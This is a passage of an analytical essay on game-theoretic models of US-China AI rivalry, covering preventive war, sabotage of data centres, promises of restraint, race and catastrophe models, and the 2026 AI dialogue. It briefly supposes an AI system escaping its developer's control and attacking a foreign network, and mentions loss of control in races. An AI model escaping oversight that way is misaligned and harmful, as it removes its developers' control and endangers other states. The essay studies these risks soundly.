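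Speed also affects the risk of war differently from transparency. If each year of ambiguity carries a 5% risk of war, the total risk is 40% over ten years but 14% over three. But if racing raised the yearly risk to about 16%, three years would carry about the same total risk as ten years at 5%. Brundage thinks competition at such speed leads companies and states to neglect safety and gives leaders less time to respond in a crisis. A faster race could also leave a rival too little time to notice a programme and deter it.

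The argument for transparency is stronger, although moderate transparency may achieve little. In the running example, better detection reduces the risk of war only slightly until it is good enough to stop T from investing. Kreps herself points out that AI has no equivalent of counting missiles, so it is unclear whether published tests and estimates of computing power would be enough.

### Sabotage short of war

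A government that would never risk a nuclear war might still damage a rival's data centres with a cyberattack or bribe someone to corrupt an AI model. It risks much less with sabotage than with war, so sabotage can restore the difference that nuclear weapons had removed between the two bargaining models.

Take the nuclear version of the example, in which open war costs 0.6. Suppose D can instead sabotage T's programme at a cost to itself of 0.05, with an 80% chance of stopping it. Sabotage saves D 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 on average, so D uses it if T's rise is given. If T chooses whether to invest and D always sees the investment, T has only a 20% chance of gaining 0.45. That chance is worth 0.09, slightly less than the programme costs, so T does not invest and no sabotage occurs.

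Hendrycks and colleagues hope for this outcome, but it depends on very reliable sabotage. If sabotage worked only half the time, T would expect to gain 0.225 and would invest. D would sabotage T's programmes, but some would survive. Rivals could then spend years damaging each other's AI projects without persuading anyone to stop.

Sabotage could also lead to the war that D wants to avoid. If sabotage worked 80% of the time and D would lose the full 0.6 in a resulting war, it would still be worthwhile as long as the chance of escalation was below about a half. Mueller observes that covert attacks are hard to attribute, and therefore hard to deter by threatening retaliation. But secrecy can also make sabotage a weaker deterrent, because T's engineers may mistake it for an ordinary fault, repair the damage and carry on.

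Mueller notes that an attacker may try a low-cost attack even when it will almost certainly fail. Similarly, when D's intelligence is poor, the low cost of sabotage may lead D to attack a programme that does not exist. In the example, D finds sabotage worthwhile if it puts the chance of a hidden programme above 14%, compared with 44% for an open attack in the original version.

Suppose D detects only half of T's programmes and uses sabotage instead of open attack. By the same reasoning as in Debs and Monteiro's game, T invests about 24% of the time and D carries out sabotage 95% of the time. Three quarters of D's operations are against a T that was not investing. The example leaves out the harm these operations would do to T. Real data centres also serve ordinary customers, so the harm could be large enough for a government that had held back to retaliate, or to conclude that holding back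 had gained it nothing.

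## What a chosen AI build-up implies for bargaining and restraint

The United States could try to reassure China by promising not to build AI that would greatly increase American power, or by building such AI and promising not to use it against China. No court can enforce either promise, so China would need some other reason to believe it.

If T's rise is given, only a promise about how T will use its new power can help. If T chooses whether to rise, it can instead promise not to build, which is easier to check. Inspectors in a data centre can see whether a state is training a new model, but not how its next president will use the model.

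In Debs and Monteiro's game, if T could never use its new strength, it would have no reason to pay for it. But AI also brings profits and scientific discoveries, so a government might sincerely want to keep building it while giving up some of its military uses.

### Promising not to use the power

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI allowed it to do so easily. They doubt that AI will bring such dominance, but think the fear of it could be enough to cause a preventive war. A promise of restraint would also have to cover AI from private companies. According to a study they cite, Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

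In the running example, T has to give up only part of what it could gain. Peace holds if D can count on T to demand no more than about 0.42 next year, instead of 0.7, because the programme's effect is then smaller than the cost of preventive war. Patell and Guest's promise is looser in one respect, since a state could leave its rival's government in place and still use AI to dictate terms over trade or Taiwan. The promise would reassure China only if China mainly fears the worst outcome.

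Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The people in charge may also change, or become more ambitious once dominance is within reach.

Their models show why some expensive gestures would fail to reassure a rival. A state that may be restrained or aggressive sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the state becomes dominant and chooses whether to exploit this. Suppose that domination is worth 0.5 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would reduce either type's payoff by 0.2. The restrained state would spend up to 0.2 to avoid the war. The aggressive state would spend up to 0.7, because avoiding the war would also let it dominate later. Any expense large enough to deter the aggressive state would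 also deter the restrained one, so spending money up front cannot show that a state is restrained.

A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise not to exploit its dominance can deter it from doing so. If the penalty is at least 0.5, even an aggressive state has no reason to break the promise, and its rival doesn't need to know whether it is aggressive. The measures that Patell and Guest consider are meant to create such a penalty, reveal good intentions, or make exploitation physically difficult.

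| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges | Breaking them would damage the country's reputation | A dominant state may not care, and its voters may approve |
| Officials known for restraint, and more say for Congress over the use of force | Decision-makers would be less inclined to attack, and others could object | Officials change, and a quick or covert strike may escape the rules |
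| AI systems trained to respect other states' sovereignty | The systems would refuse to help with an attack | Nobody can yet make such refusals reliable, and retraining can cheaply remove them |
| A deposit of AI chips in another country | The United States would lose the chips if it broke its promise | The deposit may be too small, or the United States may take it back by force |
| Weapons that work only in defence | They could not launch a first strike | The United States could keep other weapons or deceive the sensors |
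| Automatic shutdown of important systems after a first strike | An attack would bring an immediate penalty | A false alarm could trigger it, and new systems might lack it |

The deposit of chips is among the more promising ideas because the United States could still use the chips remotely as long as it kept its promise. A deposit of money is harder to design because the United States could attack once it got the money back. But the size of any deposit is a problem. In the running example, T's new strength brings it an extra 0.5 next year, so the deposit would have to be worth at least five times what the programme cost.

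The automatic shutdown has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Sanctions are much easier to reverse than the destruction of a country's military data centres, so a government would want far more certainty before accepting a similar trigger.

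Measures that remove the ability to exploit AI resemble the bargains over capabilities that Chadefaux thinks can prevent war. They are hard to apply because a system that is good at science in general may help invent a weapon, even if it refuses to fire one. It may also help build a successor that does not refuse. A rival would also have to make sure that no secret system exists, which could require it to track large amounts of computing power across the United States.

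The danger that leaders will change is harder to remove. In Patell and Guest's appendix, a rival holds back only if the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive is no greater than the harm of preventive war divided by the harm of being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as the war, the rival attacks when that chance is above 10%. Patell and Guest apply this condition to promises backed by penalties, but in their model a large enough penalty also deters an aggressive state, so a change of leader makes no difference. The danger remains if the new leaders want domination more than those who set the penalty expected.

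Patell and Guest think these measures would probably not be enough if China were sure that the United States would achieve dominance and want to use it. They are more hopeful if China is uncertain or expects to catch up eventually, because then the promise only has to hold for a time. The running example partly supports this view. D attacks if it thinks the chance that T will use its full strength is above 44%. Several weak measures that together lowered D's estimate from 50% to 40% would therefore prevent a war, but they would not if they lowered it from 90% to 80%.

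### Promising not to build

An agreement can slow AI down only if both governments can stop their own developers. Some American companies have paused voluntarily, but a treaty would also have to bind a company that thought it was about to win. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled. This should make it easier for Beijing to order a halt, but perhaps also to continue in secret.

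Each state also has to verify that the other has stopped training AI models. This is somewhat simpler than verifying a promise about how a model will be used, because an inspector only has to find out whether training is taking place, not what the model would do in a war. But inspectors can still easily miss research programmes inside a data centre.

In the same volume, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members could require watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. Being able to tell the two apart could make a promise about military use easier to trust. It would help less with an agreement on the pace of AI development, because civilian models would continue to improve and a government could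 later adapt them.

Finally, each state has to do better by stopping than by racing, which depends on what the other does.

### When both states can race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose at the same time between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will reach AGI first. If only one country accelerates, it is more likely to win. If either accelerates, both face the added risk, such as losing control of the AI.

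Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 10 and reaching it second is worth 2. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to get there first, but a country that accelerates alone does so 80% of the time. The table gives the average payoffs for a small and a larger shared cost.

| What the countries do | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
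| One accelerates | 7.4 for it, 2.6 for the other | 5.4 for it, 0.6 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When the shared cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 5 instead of 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 3, neither wants to accelerate alone, but each still wants to accelerate if the other does. Both outcomes in which they do the same thing are then equilibria, and the difficulty is reaching the better one. Let A be the value of winning, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a country wins if only its rival accelerates, and c the shared cost. The prisoner's dilemma arises when

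(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before it counts the risk. Here it is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4.

Even when the risk is greater than this gain, a country should keep to the baseline only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With these payoffs, it needs to think the chance of that is at least 2.4 divided by the shared cost, which is 80% when the cost is 3 and 20% when the cost is 12. If both governments believe a race would be very dangerous, that belief can therefore make up for some lack of trust. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments hold the same view of the danger.

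They also consider a race over many rounds in which AGI may arrive in any round. Cooperation is easier when AGI seems far away, because the returns before it arrives matter more. Suppose the shared cost is 1 and each country has to choose one pace for the whole race. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the baseline has to yield about 0.16 more per round than accelerating alone for cooperation to hold. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 1.4 more. An agreement that works today may therefore fail when both sides think AGI is near.

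The countries in this model can neither attack nor bargain, and even the slower pace leads to AGI. So the model explains why a race may be hard to slow, but it cannot show whether the race would end in war or whether the threat of war would prevent the race.

Leaving out bargaining also matters. If the winner could be relied on to hand over 2.4 of its 10, neither country would gain by accelerating alone, even with a shared cost of 1. But this depends on the winner keeping a promise not to exploit its gains from AGI fully. A country that expects the winner to keep that promise has less reason to race.

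### A disaster that both sides would suffer

Tan (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about shared danger in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the model, two states each decide when to deploy AGI. Waiting makes AGI safer, but the first state to deploy it takes nearly all the benefits if it works, while both suffer equally if it goes wrong.

Suppose that AGI is worth 60, costs 10 to deploy, and has an even chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each state 100. The state that deploys first expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30. The other gets nothing if AGI works and still bears the risk, so it expects −50. Both figures include the expected loss of 50 from a catastrophe, so that loss doesn't affect whether a state prefers to lead or follow. Leading is better than following whenever AGI is worth more than 20, but deploying brings an expected loss unless AGI is worth at least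 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe cost each state 200, the region would extend to 220.

The shared cost also cancels out in Abraham and colleagues' model, because a country cannot avoid it by holding back once a rival accelerates. Tan, however, takes the rival's acceleration as the default, because the race has already begun.

The result depends mostly on this assumption. If neither state deploys, neither suffers a catastrophe, so a state that expects its rival to wait prefers waiting, which gives it 0, to deploying, which gives it −30. With the numbers above, deploying is better only if the state thinks there is more than a 60% chance that its rival will otherwise deploy. If the catastrophe costs 200, the chance has to exceed 80%, and at 1,000 it has to exceed 96%. A greater danger therefore discourages deployment as long as each state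 thinks the other might hold back.

The risk of catastrophe can also encourage states to race if each thinks it is more careful than the other. A state that believes its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40% has an extra reason to go first, and that reason is stronger the larger the catastrophe would be. Tan sees this reasoning in AI company leaders who justify racing by saying they care more about safety than their rivals do.

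Tan's states can only deploy AGI or wait; they cannot negotiate. Tan considers two remedies that an outside authority or a treaty might introduce. One is a deposit that a state forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. To make states wait until deployment benefits them jointly, the deposit would have to be twice the loss from the catastrophe, which Tan admits is impossible if the catastrophe is global ruin. The other is sharing the benefits. In the example, the second state would need about 45% of them.

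Tan also doubts that monitoring alone can keep the peace. Monitoring would reassure both states while AGI was still far off, because each could see that the other was not about to deploy. Once AGI was close, it might have the opposite effect, because a state that saw its rival about to win could rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own. Sharing the benefits of AGI would reduce this temptation.

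A model that leaves out attack also omits a further danger. The loss from a catastrophe cancels out when a state compares leading with following, but not when it compares either with an attack that would stop AGI altogether. If a state is sure that its rival will deploy, it would accept a loss of up to 30 from such an attack rather than deploy first. If the loss from the catastrophe is 200 instead of 100, it would accept up to 80. A shared danger that fails to slow a race may therefore still give states a reason to end the race by force.

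Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, does include attacks. The US and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the basic game is another prisoner's dilemma, and in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Because sabotage is worthwhile whatever the other side does, a state that holds back is sabotaged anyway, so sabotage can't deter anything. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, have a conditional threat in mind.

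Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repeated play sometimes allows cooperation. Conditions for cooperation appear in Root's model only when it includes risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous AI. The basic game does not let either state offer the other something in return for ending its sabotage.

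### Restraint without threats of attack

If threats are dangerous, perhaps states should find other ways to feel secure. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for attacks and accidents involving AI.

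Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still have to make the products. As a result, no single advance would let one country dominate the rest. He thinks Cold War peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and that a standing threat to strike first would reverse this logic.

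If each step has only a small effect on the balance of power, a rival would lose more by attacking than by accepting the step, so it can easily keep a promise not to attack. But small steps can add up. In Krainin's model, a patient state may fight to stop a rival's slow rise, even if it would tolerate any single year's gain. Mazarr's advice to keep investing partly addresses this problem, because a state that keeps up with its rival does not decline.

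The promise not to attack has a drawback if the effect is large. In the running example, if D could bind itself never to attack, T would build and D would lose 0.45. So D would not want to make that promise, and T would have little reason to believe it.

Frelinger and Mueller propose developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as these appear, as well as making the AI industry more resilient. Such defences reduce what a rival can gain from its programme. If they cut T's war payoff next year from 0.7 to 0.4, the effect of T's investment would fall to 0.18, and D would no longer have a reason to attack. Unlike hardening data centres, developing these defences does not make it safer for a state to start a threatening build-up.

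In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds rewards as another option. A state that leads in AI could share some of the technology or be more open about its work, so that its rival has more to lose from an attack. The leader would lose part of its advantage, but peace would become more attractive even to a rival that doubts every promise.

### Enforcing restraint

In a passage that Patell and Guest quote, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use" superintelligence against them. Judging by the models, Hendrycks and Khoja are right to want enforcement, but it does not have to be an attack.

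In the earlier race with a shared cost of 1, both countries could agree to keep to the baseline, and one could then secretly accelerate. If the other finds out in time, it can accelerate too. Its threat to do so is believable because accelerating gives it 5 instead of 2.6. The cheater then gets 5 instead of the 6 it had under the agreement. If the cheater escapes detection, it gets 7.4. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of timely detection is at least 58%. The agreement needs good monitoring, but neither country has to threaten war.

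This fails if the cheated country cannot catch up. A state with far fewer chips may discover the violation but be unable to counter it by racing. In the example, it would be left with 2.6 and would prefer any attack that restored the baseline at a cost of less than 3.4. Threats of attack therefore matter most to the state that is behind, which may also be the least able to carry them out. An agreement that left both countries able to resume racing quickly would depend less on such threats but would also make cheating faster.

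AGI makes this kind of enforcement harder because a cheater may need to succeed only once. Abraham and colleagues' game ends when AGI arrives, so nobody can punish a violation after that. A treaty would have to slow development enough that inspectors could notice a violation and the other government could respond before the cheater won.

### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have at least begun to discuss the subject. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November. In its statement on 26 September, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree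 on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

An incident channel could help with information problems. For example, if an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked a foreign network, the developer's government could explain the attack before the victim treated it as an act of war. But the channel does not limit what either country may build or how they may use it. Four days after the announcement, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*).

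Patell and Guest consider private diplomatic assurances weak evidence of intentions because governments give up nothing by making them. They still see regular talks as useful, since governments need somewhere to negotiate stronger commitments and to find out whether the other side believes them. Talks about incidents are a reasonable place to start because neither government has to give up any power to take part. For the same reason, taking part is little evidence of whether either would agree to slow down.
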